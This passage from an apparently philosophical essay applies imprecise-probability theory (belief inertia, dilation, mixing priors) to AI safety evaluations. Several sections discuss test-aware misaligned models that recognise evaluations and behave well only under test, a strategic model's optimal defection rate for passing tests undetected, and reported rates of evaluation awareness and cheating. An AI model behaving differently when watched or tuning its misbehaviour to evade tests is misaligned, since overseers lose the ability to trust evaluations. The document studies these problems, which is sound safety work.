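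The lower and upper probabilities stay where they were however much evidence comes in, which is called belief inertia. For example, ten independent passes multiply the odds of S by about 9,500. This raises a member that started at 0.0001 to 0.49, but one that started at 0.0000001 is still below 0.001. The previsions-based and sensitivity definitions both class each of the ten passes as irrelevant to S. An assessor who would release the model only at a lower probability above 0.9 could never release it.

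The philosopher Isaac Levi discussed the problem in 1980. The problem will be common if we accept the Chance Grounding Thesis, which Roger White and Aron Vallinder examine. This thesis requires a credal set to include every probability function compatible with what the person knows about objective chances. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* gives the example of an alien coin with two sides and an unfamiliar shape. For all its finder knows, the coin might always land on the same side, so before any tosses, the probability of either side on toss 1,001 ranges from 0 to 1. The range is the same after a thousand tosses that all landed on the first side.

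Dogmatic priors of 0 and 1 are one cause of inertia, since no evidence can move them, but removing them is not enough. Bradley describes a family of priors for a coin of unknown bias in which every member learns. The same mathematics applies to a model that works through a series of tasks, some of them clean (free of severe unauthorised actions). After s clean tasks out of n, a member's probability that the next task will be clean is

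$$\frac{\gamma\lambda+s}{\lambda+n}$$

Here γ is the member's probability before any tasks, and λ measures how slowly that probability changes with evidence. With γ = 0.5, a thousand clean tasks raise the probability to 0.995 if λ is 10, but only to 0.5005 if λ is a million. Every member's probability would approach the true rate with enough tasks. But if λ has no upper limit, a record of any given length leaves some members' probabilities almost unchanged.

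Vallinder proved in 2018 that inertia does not require an interval from 0 to 1. We can see this in the same family by limiting γ to between 0.2 and 0.8 while letting λ be any positive number. After a thousand clean tasks, every member is more confident that the next task will be clean, and the upper probability has risen from 0.8 to 1. The lower probability is still 0.2, because members with γ = 0.2 stay as close to 0.2 as we like if λ is large enough. This is U-confirmation in Elkin's scheme. He described it as a case in which the pessimists refuse to budge, but here even the pessimists have become slightly more confident.

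Some writers accept inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Peter Walley, who thought that a set with the full range of priors is a trivial model of a trivial state of mind and shouldn't be expected to be useful in practice. Bradley agrees in the case of complete ignorance. The set of all probability functions includes some perverse ones, which assign tails a probability close to one after a toss lands heads. Someone who cannot rule those out has no reason to treat past tosses as a guide to future ones, so it would be strange if she could learn from them.

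That defence doesn't cover safety evaluations very well. The people who run a test have usually designed it, and they know something about how safe and unsafe models would respond. Bradley calls this "structured ignorance", as when a person doesn't know a coin's bias but knows she is watching coin tosses and can hope to learn from them. An assessor in the same position needs a credal set, or a rule for updating it, that lets her learn.

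### Ways to escape inertia

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to exclude extreme priors. Rinard argues that nobody's state of belief ever calls for the full range from 0 to 1. If the lowest prior in the set is 0.05, six independent passes in the running example raise the lower probability to 0.928, and a seventh raises it above 0.95, to 0.970.

It is hard to justify 0.05 as the lowest prior. If the lowest prior were 0.001, reaching the same threshold would take eleven passes. Vallinder objects that the evidence doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes the same objection on behalf of evidentialists, who think that evidence alone should determine belief, and adds that a cut-off commits people to strong opinions for which they have no evidence. It argues that if the probability of the alien coin landing on its first side is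 at most 0.95 on each toss, then the probability that a very long series of tosses all land on that side must be tiny. This is true if the tosses are independent, since 0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006. But a prior in the set could give a probability of 0.95 to the coin always landing on the first side, and it would then give a series of any length a probability of at least 0.95. The second objection therefore fails unless the set leaves out such priors. The first is sound, but like Carr's argument from arbitrariness, it is weaker against assessors who never claimed that the evidence determines their credal set. They can publish the cut-off before the test, and anyone who prefers another can redo the calculation.

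Elkin wants to keep the extreme priors because he thinks only they represent complete ignorance, so he proposes changing the updating rule instead. Under his rule, credal set replacement, a person removes the members of the set that new evidence makes implausible and adds any that it makes plausible. In his example, someone knows nothing about a coin and has only the priors 0 and 1 for heads. When she learns that the coin is fair, she replaces both with 0.5.

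Elkin admits that he has no precise rule for choosing the new members. His example is also a weak argument for replacement, because she could have reached 0.5 without it. Suppose she had started with the full range of priors and always matched her probabilities to known chances. Members that gave "the coin is fair" zero probability would have dropped out when she learned it was true, and ordinary updating would have taken the rest to 0.5. A passed evaluation is harder to handle because it doesn't provide a probability for S. The assessors would have to choose the new members after seeing the result, and they might be tempted to choose ones that suited them.

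The proposal to drop members that gave the evidence a very small probability is easier to state in advance. Suppose assessors start with every prior strictly between 0 and 1, and set the cut-off at 1% of the largest probability that the set allowed for the results. After six passes in the running example, this removes every prior below about 0.006, and the lower probability of S is 0.593. After ten passes it is 0.990. The rule overcomes inertia, but the lower probability now depends on the choice of 1%, as it previously depended on the choice of a lowest prior. After many passes, the rule has nearly the same effect as excluding priors below 0.01 at the start.

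Sarah Moss proposes using global constraints, which apply to a credal set as a whole rather than to each member. If members still update separately by Bayes's theorem, a set that contains every prior between 0 and 1 cannot narrow. A global constraint could prevent this inertia by ruling out that set as a starting point, or by changing which members belong to it after the evidence arrives. Either way, assessors would need a constraint specific enough to determine how far a particular pass should raise the lower probability.

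Henry Kyburg's approach uses no priors. It defines a probability as an interval based on known frequencies in the groups a thing belongs to. If between 90% and 95% of swans are white, and all we know about a bird is that it is a swan, then the probability that it is white is the interval from 0.90 to 0.95. If we learn that it is an Australian swan, and that only 1% to 5% of those are white, we use the interval for Australian swans, 0.01 to 0.05, and ignore the one for swans in general. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, this approach avoids inertia under surprisingly general conditions. In simple cases such as repeated tosses of a coin, the interval narrows as more tosses are recorded.

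For an AI model, the method would need a record of similar models that passed the same evaluation and later proved safe or unsafe. Without one, the interval for S is again 0 to 1, and the model's own passes do not supply the missing frequency. Assessors with such a record could often have defended a prior in the first place. The method also does not update by Bayes's theorem, and the article concedes that Kyburgian probabilities are therefore unattractive as a guide to ideally rational decisions.

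Excluding extreme priors is the best of these options for safety evaluations. It requires an arbitrary choice, as do the rules for replacing or removing members, but evaluators choose which priors to exclude before they see the result, and everyone can see what they chose.

### Dilation

With some credal sets, the interval for S widens whatever the test result. Suppose every member assigns S a probability of exactly 0.5, but the assessors are unsure whether the evaluation is valid. If it is valid, safe models pass and unsafe ones fail. If it is not, unsafe models recognise the test, behave perfectly and pass, while safe ones make careless mistakes and fail. Under each member, validity is independent of whether this model is safe and has some probability v, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set.

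A pass can then happen in two ways. Either the model is safe and the test is valid, which has probability 0.5v, or the model is unsafe and the test is invalid, which has probability 0.5(1 − v). These add up to 0.5, so

$$P(S\mid \text{pass})=\frac{0.5v}{0.5}=v\qquad\qquad P(S\mid \text{fail})=\frac{0.5(1-v)}{0.5}=1-v$$

After a pass, the members' probabilities for S run from 0.1 to 0.9. After a failure they run from 0.9 to 0.1, which is the same interval. Before the test, the assessors agree on 0.5 and know that either result will spread their probabilities over this interval.

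The widening depends on the assumption that an invalid test reverses the results. If an invalid test instead let every model pass, a pass would raise the probability of S to between 0.526 and 0.909. A failure would lower it to 0, because only an unsafe model in a valid test could fail.

The sensitivity theory has a category for dilation, whereas the previsions-based definition does not classify the case and interval dominance leaves both S and "not safe" undominated. Member by member, a pass is evidence of safety for those that make the test probably valid and evidence against safety for those that make it probably invalid. Confirmation is therefore indeterminate, and we can trace this to the members' different probabilities that the test is valid.

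### Is dilation a defect?

Philosophers usually discuss dilation with coins. Eva and Stern use an example from White in *Comparative Opinion Loss*. One coin is fair and has heads and tails. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. Someone tosses both and tells you either that the first coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the second landed grey. Your probability for heads was exactly 0.5 before the message, and either message widens it to the whole range from 0 to 1.

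White considers this absurd, because the message seems to give you no information about a coin you know is fair. He also appeals to the principle of Reflection, which says roughly that you should now have the opinion you expect to have later, when you know more. You can foresee that your probability for heads will cover the whole range, so Reflection implies that it should cover the whole range already. But then you would be ignoring your knowledge that the coin is fair. Eva and Stern describe this as a conflict between Reflection and the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that people should match their beliefs to known chances. Some philosophers think the conflict decisively refutes imprecise credences.

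The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies, one of which is to imagine a group of people who each have precise opinions. In the evaluation example, an assessor with v = 0.9 moves to a probability of 0.9 for S after a pass and 0.1 after a failure, while a colleague with v = 0.1 moves to 0.1 after a pass and 0.9 after a failure. Neither is being unreasonable, and they now disagree more about S because they disagreed about the test. If one person can be undecided between those two views, her range of probabilities for S can reasonably widen in the same way.

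Each member also satisfies Reflection. A pass and a failure are equally probable, so each member's expected probability after the test is the average of v and 1 − v, which is 0.5, the probability they started with. The violation appears only if we describe the assessors by the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 and ignore which member gives which probability. The members who trusted the test are at the top of the interval after a pass and at the bottom after a failure, so the two results produce different states of belief with the same bounds.

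Other replies trace the oddity to something other than credal sets. Hart and Titelbaum point out that learning an "if and only if" statement has surprising effects even for someone with precise probabilities. Eva and Stern argue that something like dilation happens even to people who have no numerical probabilities and only compare propositions, with judgements such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that". Even very weak rules for such judgements can require a person to become less opinionated as she learns more. If they are right, going back to a single prior avoids dilation only because it forces the person to compare every pair of propositions. Eva and Stern do not say which of the rules, if any, we should give up.

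These replies persuade me that dilation can accurately describe what a test has shown, but the practical difficulty remains. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, new information has positive expected value for a person with precise probabilities. Dilation undermines this result when probabilities are imprecise. The assessor in the evaluation example would pay up to £0.50 for a bet on safety before the test, and at most £0.10 after either outcome. If her rule were to release a model whenever its lower probability of safety is at least 0.4, she could release this one only by refusing to test it. Bradley and Katie Steele have argued that part of Good's result still holds for imprecise probabilities, but a release rule like this one needs changing.

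White's argument also has less force for AI models than for coins, because nobody knows the objective chance that a new model is safe. Assessors who foresee that their interval will spread to 0.1–0.9 can therefore obey Reflection by adopting that interval from the start, but this doesn't prevent dilation. If the set contains every combination of a prior and a value of v, both between 0.1 and 0.9, either test result widens the interval to 0.012–0.988. Adopting that wider interval from the start leads to further widening, and repeating the process brings the interval closer to the full range from 0 to 1. Assessors who adopt the full range avoid dilation but face inertia.

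Finding out whether the test is valid is more useful to assessors. If they could establish that v is at least 0.8, a pass would raise S from 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, and a failure would lower it to between 0.1 and 0.2. A safe model passes with probability v and an unsafe one with probability 1 − v, so members that assign different values to v have different likelihoods.

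## When priors disagree about how an unsafe model behaves in a test

Members of the set of priors can have different likelihoods even if they assign the same pass rate to each kind of model. "Unsafe" covers several kinds of model with different pass rates, so P(E | ¬S) is an average of those rates, weighted by the prior. Assessors who weight the kinds differently may disagree about whether a pass is evidence of safety at all.

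### Careless models and test-aware models

Suppose a model can be unsafe in either of two ways. A careless model behaves no better in the evaluation than elsewhere, and passes with probability 0.30. A test-aware model recognises the evaluation, behaves well while it lasts, and passes with probability 0.99. A safe model passes with probability 0.95, as before. These figures are hypothetical. Write t for the probability that the model is test-aware, given that it is unsafe. Then

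$$P(E\mid \neg S)=0.30(1-t)+0.99t=0.30+0.69t$$

By the sign formula, a pass raises the probability of S when this figure is below 0.95 and lowers it when the figure is above 0.95. The figure equals 0.95 when t is 0.65/0.69, or about 0.942. A pass therefore lowers the probability of S for any assessor who assigns more than about 94% of her probability for "unsafe" to test-aware models.

| t | P(pass if unsafe) | Likelihood ratio | P(S) after a pass, from 0.5 |
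|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 3.17 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 0.438 | 2.17 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 1.47 | 0.596 |
| 0.942 | 0.950 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.98 | 0.976 | 0.97 | 0.493 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.96 | 0.490 |

Suppose two assessors each give S a prior of 0.5. The first splits the remaining 0.5 into 0.4 for a careless model and 0.1 for a test-aware one, so her t is 0.2. The second splits it into 0.01 and 0.49, so his t is 0.98. They agree on all three pass rates, but a pass raises her probability for S to 0.684 and lowers his to 0.493. Confirmation is therefore indeterminate for any credal set that contains both of their probability functions. Excluding dogmatic priors, those of 0 or 1, would not remove the disagreement, because neither assessor has one.

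Elkin's worry that a slightly different prior might give a different verdict is justified here. A pass raises an assessor's probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.5004 if t = 0.94, but lowers it to 0.4986 if t = 0.95. The difference is tiny, and even for an assessor who is certain that an unsafe model would be test-aware, the probability falls only to 0.490. In this example, a pass can raise confidence in safety a good deal but can lower it only slightly, and calling the result "indeterminate" hides that. Assessors would learn more from the range of likelihood ratios across the set, which for the two colleagues runs from 0.97 to 2.17.

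The colleague with t = 0.98 also has to treat a failure as evidence that the model is safe. He thinks a failure has probability 0.05 if the model is safe and about 0.024 if it is unsafe, so seeing one would raise his probability for S from 0.5 to 0.678. Assessors can use this to check whether they believe that a pass is evidence against safety. If a failure would not make them more confident that the model is safe, then either they assign careless models more than 6% of their total probability for unsafe models, or they don't think that safe models fail more often than test-aware ones.

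### Why safe models have to fail sometimes

A pass can lower the probability of S only if some kind of unsafe model passes more often than a safe one, which is impossible if safe models always pass. In that case, a pass raises the probability of S under every member that gives S a prior probability strictly between 0 and 1, unless that member gives an unsafe model probability 1 of passing.

With the other two pass rates fixed, a pass counts against safety when t exceeds (a − 0.30)/0.69, where a is the probability that a safe model passes. This threshold is 0.986 if safe models pass 98% of the time and 0.870 if they pass 90% of the time. If they pass at least 99% of the time, a pass does not count against safety at any value of t.

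A safe model can fail a test by chance. If S allows one severe unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, a model exactly at that limit is safe, but it has about a 10% chance of failing a 1,000-task test that allows none. A faulty test can also fail a model that did nothing wrong. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who builds such tests full time, discusses a security review in which the test's designers counted some of the model's requests as cheating. The post argues that the requests were harmless and that the model was looking for the most likely flaw in the service, as the task required.

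"Safe" also covers several kinds of model, including careful ones and ones barely within the limit. P(E | S) is therefore an average too, and members can disagree about it for the same reason.

### A thousand tests without a failure

A careless unsafe model would almost certainly slip at some point in a long evaluation, so passing one seems to confirm that a model is safe even when priors are imprecise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines this reasoning with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developer gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if none reveals insecure code. An aligned model always writes secure code. A misaligned model, which has goals its developer did not intend, has a fixed 1% chance of "defecting" on each test by writing insecure code. The prior probability of misalignment is 50%.

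The misaligned model passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043. The odds of misalignment therefore fall from even to about 1 to 23,000, which Kovařík and colleagues give as less than 1 in 20,000. They call this safety case naïve because it treats the model's behaviour as fixed, when a capable model might behave differently in a test. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a misaligned model defects on 1% of tests. A model that defected on one test in 1,000 would pass them all with probability 0.37, and a pass would reduce even odds of misalignment only to about 1 to 2.7.

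Kovařík and colleagues do not consider a mixture of careless models and models that never defect in tests, but it is easy to add one to their example. Let t now be the share of the unsafe probability that belongs to models that never defect in tests. Then

$$P(E\mid \neg S)=t+(1-t)\,0.99^{1000}\ge t$$

Since an aligned model always passes, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this probability, so it cannot exceed 1/t.

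| t | Cap on the likelihood ratio | P(S) after 1,000 passes, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (the ratio is about 23,000) | 0.99996 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 |

Even a small t weakens the evidence a lot. If t = 0.01, meaning an unsafe model has a 1% chance of being the kind that never defects in tests, the odds of misalignment after the pass are about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 23,000. More tests do not help much. The first 460 raise the probability of S from 0.5 to about 0.981 and the next 540 raise it to 0.990, but a million more would barely change it, because almost all the remaining probability of "unsafe" is by then on models that these tests cannot catch.

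As long as aligned models never fail, a pass still superconfirms S for any set in which every member has a non-dogmatic prior and a t below 1. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an aligned model might sometimes make mistakes, and in a long evaluation small error rates add up. A model with a 0.1% chance of failing each test by accident would pass all 1,000 tests with probability only 0.368. If safe models behave this way, a pass counts against safety for every member with t above about 0.37. For a member with t = 0.5 and a prior probability of 0.5 for S, a pass lowers the probability of S to 0.424, whereas it would raise it to 0.667 if safe models made no mistakes.

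Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by tolerating a few failures. If up to three failures in 1,000 count as a pass, the error-prone safe model passes with probability 0.98 and the careless model, which defects 1% of the time, passes with probability 0.01. A pass then raises the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.660 for a member with t = 0.5. Tolerating failures only makes sense when a safe model could plausibly make them, and evaluators would have to set the limit before the test.

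### When a model adapts to the test

Kovařík and colleagues then treat the misaligned model as a player in a game and assume it picks the behaviour that best serves its goals. This requires the model only to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, not to have desires or real understanding.

If such a model can always distinguish tests from real use and its goals concern only what happens in real use, it passes every test. This is the case t = 1, and the tests provide no evidence about how it will behave after release.

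Suppose instead that the model cannot distinguish them at all. It must then use one defection rate everywhere, and a higher rate makes it more likely to fail the evaluation. If it gains one unit from each defection in real use and nothing otherwise, its best rate p is the one that maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000}\,p$$

which is 1/1,001. At that rate it passes with probability of about 0.37. If its developer then releases it for 10,000 uses, it writes insecure code about 10 times.

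If a model is equally likely to be aligned or of this kind, a pass raises the probability that it is aligned from 0.5 to 0.73. This figure hardly depends on the number of tests. A model of this kind misbehaves less often as the evaluation gets longer, so its probability of passing at its best rate is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for any long evaluation. More tests make it less harmful without making it easier to catch. With 10,000 tests, its best rate would be one in 10,001, so a hypothesis like S, which allows a rate of one in 10,000, would be true of it even though it is misaligned.

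Kovařík and colleagues warn against assuming that a developer can make the harm as small as it likes by adding tests. The result fails if the model can do damage that evaluators do not notice, or if it is sometimes certain that it is in real use. They also analyse a model that only occasionally sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test or in real use. Extra tests may be useless if these signs are common in real use, but can help to catch the model if the signs are common in tests and rare in real use. To judge how strongly a long run of passes supports a model's safety, assessors therefore need evidence about how well actual models can distinguish tests from real use.

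### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, including its written reasoning, and in its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared these two kinds of evidence in six openly available models. They derived a measure from how each model's activations differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator, then used it to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the measure scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But when another AI model read 3,000 answers from each of the six, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.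 Answers to the questions that the measure rated most test-like were hardly more likely to mention a test.

What a model writes is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it recognises a test. The internal measure, however, may partly have detected differences in subject and style between test questions and real conversations, rather than the model's recognition of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but noted that they were probably sometimes aware of it without saying so.

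The most capable models seem to recognise tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did so at significant rates and that this recognition was "not always verbalized". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes later figures from the system card (the developer's report on a new model) for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of simulated tasks, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

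*Evaluation Awareness* gives an earlier figure of about 29% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it is not directly comparable because it includes every transcript in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected its behavior. All these figures may be too low. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

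Ordinary training may be part of the reason. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task. The version that OpenAI published reports that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training that aimed only to make them more capable. The increase appeared in capability tests and games as well as in alignment tests.

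Some evaluators already decline to draw conclusions about models that often recognise tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that would not issue an alignment assessment of one advanced model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Whether recognition helps a model to pass

These rates are shares of transcripts from particular models, so they don't estimate t, which is an assessor's probability that an unsafe model would be of the test-aware kind. A model might recognise every test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Recognition changes the likelihoods only if it alters behaviour, and assessors also need to know in which direction. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that it gives little indication of the effect's direction or size.

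Some experiments suggest that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as evaluators fear. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it would mention tests less. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios that tempted it to.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a more recent example. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. If a safe model never cheats, one run in which Fable 5.2 doesn't cheat has a likelihood ratio in favor of safety of about 1.5 without the statement and 1.08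 with it. This was a quick experiment with one added sentence, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a "compliance gap" above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour.

OpenAI found the opposite effect. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's coding tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

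Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is what the models believed the test was about. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, which made ignoring the warning seem right. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample.

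*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

Evaluation awareness can therefore lower the pass rate of safe models as well as raise that of unsafe ones, and both effects make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that safe models misread the test in the first example so often that they pass with probability 0.60 instead of 0.95, while the other two rates stay the same. A pass then counts against safety once t exceeds about 0.43. In OpenAI's test, however, a higher score was still some evidence of better behaviour, at least among the six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, adds that models with better scores in the test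 also tended to do better in real use.

### Awareness or paranoia

*Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* argues that most current models are not very aware of evaluations. The author's team at first worked hard to make its tests realistic because it expected that models would not cheat if the set-up was too obvious. But models cheated even in tests that a person would find absurdly artificial. Making the tests more realistic barely increased how often they cheated, and in small experiments, adding obvious signs of a test did not reduce it. When the team asked models afterwards what a task had been about, the models often suggested it was a test of alignment, but they gave the same answer after ordinary coding tasks.

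The author thinks that the models that cheat least, such as Fable 5.2, instead have "evaluation paranoia", behaving as though almost everything were a test. The author speculates that this happens because training penalizes cheating so reliably, and contains so many badly designed alignment tests, that it rewards constant suspicion.

A paranoid model that behaves well in tests because it suspects a test would also behave well in real use, because it would suspect a test there too. If S is a claim about the rate of severe actions in deployment, such a model may well be safe, and its pass is not misleading. The author adds that the good behaviour may not last, since a more capable successor could work out that most of its tasks are not tests.

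The evidence for this view is mixed. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence told it that it was in a test, which should have made little difference if it always believed that. peralice also found that it exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, and later withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, every model mentioned a test at least twice as often in test cases as in real ones, so the models did distinguish between the two, though some also suspected a test in more than a fifth of real cases, as the paranoia view would suggest. peralice's findings are stronger as evidence about the many models that cheat whether or not the test is obvious, which fit the description of the careless model better than that of the test-aware one.

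I think t = 0 is hard to defend for a new and highly capable model, because recognising a test has changed how at least some recent models behave. The evidence doesn't establish a value near 0.94 either. The best argument for a high value is that a developer has usually trained and tested a model many times before the final evaluation. Those earlier rounds remove careless models more effectively than test-aware ones, so a model that is still unsafe by then is more likely to be test-aware. Even a single pass in the first example raises t from 0.2 to 0.45, which will matter if the model takes another test.

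Better tests can reduce the disagreement by reducing the advantage of test-aware models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, reports that models judged they were being tested about as rarely in simulated deployment as in real use, but much more often in traditional evaluations. In its December post, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal that a setting is artificial. If evaluators could lower the pass rate of test-aware models in the first example from 0.99 to 0.90, below that of safe models, a pass would superconfirm S whatever the members' values of t. Until evaluators can show such a reduction, assessors with very different values of t may be tempted to settle their disagreement by averaging their priors.

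## Mixing priors, and why convexity matters

Averaging priors can reverse a verdict that every assessor agrees on. Suppose a credal set has two members, each representing one expert's opinion. Expert 1 thinks the model is probably safe and the test is harsh, because faulty grading fails half of all safe models. Expert 2 thinks the model is probably unsafe and the test is so easy that almost any model would pass.

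| | Prior for S | P(pass if safe) | P(pass if unsafe) | P(pass) | P(S) after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 0.918 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.105 |
| Equal mixture | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.85 | 0.698 | 0.391 |

Both experts count the pass as evidence of safety, so it superconfirms S for the set that contains only their two probability functions. But under an equal mixture of the two functions, the pass lowers the probability of S from 0.5 to 0.391. Any convex set that contains both experts' functions also contains this mixture, so confirmation is indeterminate for every such set. The pass also lowers the probability of S under every other mixture that gives Expert 1 between about 2% and 97% of the weight.

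### Why the mixture reverses the verdict

Nine tenths of the mixture's probability for "safe" comes from Expert 1, so its pass rate for safe models is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545, close to his. Nine tenths of its probability for "unsafe" comes from Expert 2, so its pass rate for unsafe models is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85, close to hers. The mixture's pass rates therefore mostly reflect a harsh test for safe models and an easy test for unsafe ones.

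A general formula shows when this happens. The covariance of S and E under a probability function P is P(S ∧ E) − P(S)P(E). Dividing it by P(E) gives P(S | E) − P(S), so a pass raises the probability of S exactly when the covariance is positive. Let members 1 and 2 have covariances C₁ and C₂, give S the probabilities s₁ and s₂, and give E the probabilities e₁ and e₂. Since each member's probability for S ∧ E is its covariance plus the product se, a mixture with weight w on member 1 has covariance

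$$C=w(C_1+s_1e_1)+(1-w)(C_2+s_2e_2)-[ws_1+(1-w)s_2]\,[we_1+(1-w)e_2]$$

Multiplying out the last product and collecting terms leaves

$$C=wC_1+(1-w)C_2+w(1-w)(s_1-s_2)(e_1-e_2)$$

The first two terms add up to the weighted average of the members' covariances. The third is negative when the member who is more confident of safety is less confident of a pass. In the example, the covariances are 0.009 and 0.0045, which average 0.00675. The third term is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.415) = −0.083, so the total is −0.07625. Dividing this by 0.6975 gives the fall of 0.109.

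The mixture's new probability for S is also an average of the two experts' new probabilities, with weights proportional to the probability each gave to the pass. Expert 1 gave the pass 0.490 and Expert 2 gave it 0.905, so Expert 2's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.649. Someone who started out unsure which expert was right would take the pass as evidence for Expert 2, who thinks the model is unsafe. This shift outweighs the small increase in each expert's own probability for S.

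### Simpson's paradox and the loss of superirrelevance

The same arithmetic produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of several groups reverses in the combined data. Suppose two developers each submit 1,000 models. The first has 900 safe models, of which 450 pass, and 100 unsafe ones, of which 40 pass. The second has 100 safe models, of which 95 pass, and 900 unsafe ones, of which 810 pass. Safe models pass more often than unsafe ones at each developer, but overall 54.5% of safe models pass, compared with 85% of unsafe ones.

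An assessor who knows which developer made a model can avoid the paradox by using that developer's figures. But when two experts disagree, the assessor has no record showing whose view of the model and the test is correct.

Mixing destroys superirrelevance in the same way. The standard example comes from Jeffrey's *Indefinite Probability Judgment* (1987), and Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives the numbers. One member assigns each of two propositions a probability of 1/3, the other assigns each of them 2/3, and the propositions are independent under both members. If the propositions are S and E, the members' probabilities for S ∧ E are 1/9 and 4/9, so the equal mixture assigns it 5/18. Independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The pass is irrelevant to safety under each member, but under the mixture it raises the probability of S from 1/2 to 5/9. The covariance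 formula also gives the difference between 5/18 and 1/4, because C₁ and C₂ are zero and the third term is 1/36.

### When mixing is harmless

Write aᵢ for the pass rate that member i assigns to safe models and bᵢ for the one it assigns to unsafe models. A mixture with weights wᵢ then has

$$P(E\mid S)=\frac{\sum_i w_is_ia_i}{\sum_i w_is_i}\qquad\qquad P(E\mid\neg S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(1-s_i)b_i}{\sum_i w_i(1-s_i)}$$

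The first is a weighted average of the members' pass rates for safe models, and the second is a weighted average of their pass rates for unsafe ones. If every member's pass rate for safe models exceeds every member's pass rate for unsafe models, the first average is greater, because it is at least the smallest aᵢ and the second is at most the largest bᵢ. The sign formula then implies that a pass raises the probability of S under every mixture of members with non-dogmatic priors.

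Sharing just one of the two likelihoods is enough to rule out a reversal. If all members assign safe models the same pass rate a, and a pass is evidence of safety under each of them, then every bᵢ is below a and the condition holds. The same reasoning works if they share the pass rate for unsafe models. Mixing is also harmless if they share the prior for S, because the third term of the covariance formula is then zero. A reversal therefore requires members to differ on the prior and on both pass rates.

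In the example of careless and test-aware models, the assessors agreed on the pass rate for safe models. If each of them assigns less than 94% of their probability for "unsafe" to test-aware models, a pass superconfirms S, and it still does however their priors are averaged. This may no longer hold if they also disagree about the pass rate for safe models.

If one member's pass rate for safe models is below another's for unsafe models, some combination of priors will produce a reversal. The priors need not be far apart. With the pass rates of Experts 1 and 2, priors of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough, because the equal mixture then has pass rates of 0.68 for safe models and 0.70 for unsafe ones.

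### Levi's case for convexity

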